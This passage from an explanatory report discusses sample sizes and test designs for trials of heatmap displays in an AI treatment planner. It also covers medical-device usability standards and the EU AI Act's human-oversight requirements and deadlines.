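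The second row matters because coloured curves could reveal only three of the five suggested errors. If the heatmap helped with just those three and the researchers averaged over all five, a 20-point gain would shrink to 12 points, and the trial would need 58 reviewers per group. It is better to make the three visible errors the main comparison, which requires 26 reviewers per group. The correlation may also be higher than 0.1 for some faults, since each physicist in the margin experiment either caught every wrong margin or missed them all.

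The last row may be the most realistic for comparing real with sham heatmaps. A checklist tells reviewers where to look, so it probably has a larger effect than replacing meaningless colours with meaningful ones.

A rise in false alarms is harder to detect. With 18 reviewers judging 15 sound plans each, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 76%. The chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would be about 20%, though that fall would mean about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 sound plans.

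Most existing studies have far fewer than 344 participants. For example, the checklist study had eight physicists and the margin experiment had five. The checklist study's 14 residents contributed 70 error readings in total. Even if the checklist had given them the full 20-point gain, a comparison of that size would have had only about a 43% chance of detecting it. Larger experiments exist, such as the one with 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, but they used written cases or images that people could judge quickly. A planning trial with 344 participants would probably need a simplified online version, which would be somewhat less realistic.

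### Testing with rare errors

In the main trial, one plan in four would be faulty, far more than in a clinic. But adding sound plans quickly increases the reviewers' workload. If one plan in 50 were faulty, a reviewer would have to check 250 plans to see five faulty ones, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes per plan.

A less demanding option is to test whether reviewers catch the first faulty plan after a long run of sound ones. Each reviewer would check 49 sound plans over several days, then one faulty plan. With 18 reviewers per group, each group would produce only 18 results. If 12 reviewers caught the error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 87%. That is too imprecise for comparing the screens, but it could reveal a severe drop in attention.

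Researchers could instead slip faulty plans into real work, as Talcott and colleagues did at chart rounds. The hospital would need a reliable way to remove each plan before anyone could deliver it. Spreading the test over many months would also show whether reviewers stop looking at the colours once the display is no longer new.

### What regulators and standards expect

Medical device developers already have to consider how people might misuse their products. Nealon and colleagues recommend hazard analysis based on IEC 62366, an international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, whose main part was published in 2015 and amended in 2020. The standard separates formative evaluation, which finds problems while the design can still change, from summative evaluation, which tests the final design. Nealon and colleagues' work was formative because they redesigned the request form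 between rounds of testing. A heatmap display should go through several such rounds before a 72-person trial.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends that at least 15 people from each distinct group of users test the finished device. They should carry out the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, in realistic conditions. Physicists and oncologists would do different tasks with a planner, so a manufacturer would probably need at least 30 people. Fifteen users are enough to expose common problems, since a mistake that 18% of people make would show up at least once in about 95% of such tests. But this kind of test can't show whether the heatmap helped, because nobody reviews the same plans without it.

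DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline from 2022, covers the next stage, when a small number of clinicians first use an AI decision aid with real patients. Researchers who follow it report details such as how users were trained, how often they followed the advice and what errors occurred. These details would make a first clinical study of the heatmap easier to judge, but the guideline sets no minimum performance for the display.

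The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it, bring it to a safe halt and "remain aware" of automation bias.

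A planner with heatmaps, an override button and a warning about automation bias in its manual would seem to cover much of that list. These features wouldn't show that clinicians could oversee it effectively, and a trial with seeded errors would test that far better than a description of the display. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The COVID-19 study supports this concern, since its doctors knew to expect wrong predictions and still accepted most of them.

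Most medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper, so an AI treatment planner very probably would too. The obligations were due to apply to such devices in August 2027, but after amendments in 2026, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products covered by existing safety laws.

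Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume it meets the corresponding part of the Act. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so developers still have no agreed way to demonstrate good oversight.

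The EU's AI Act doesn't apply retroactively (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*), so planners already on sale may escape the rules. Systems placed on the market before the deadline need to comply only if they change significantly, although those intended for public authorities face a deadline in 2030.

Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a European Commission proposal to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless a later act applies specific ones. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this change when they agreed the amendments to the AI Act in May 2026, but a separate reform of medical device law still includes the idea.

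On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with six abstentions, to remove AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices, and wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the governments would follow. If the reform passes in this form, the Commission's new rules would determine how much evidence of effective oversight the developer of an AI treatment planner must provide.
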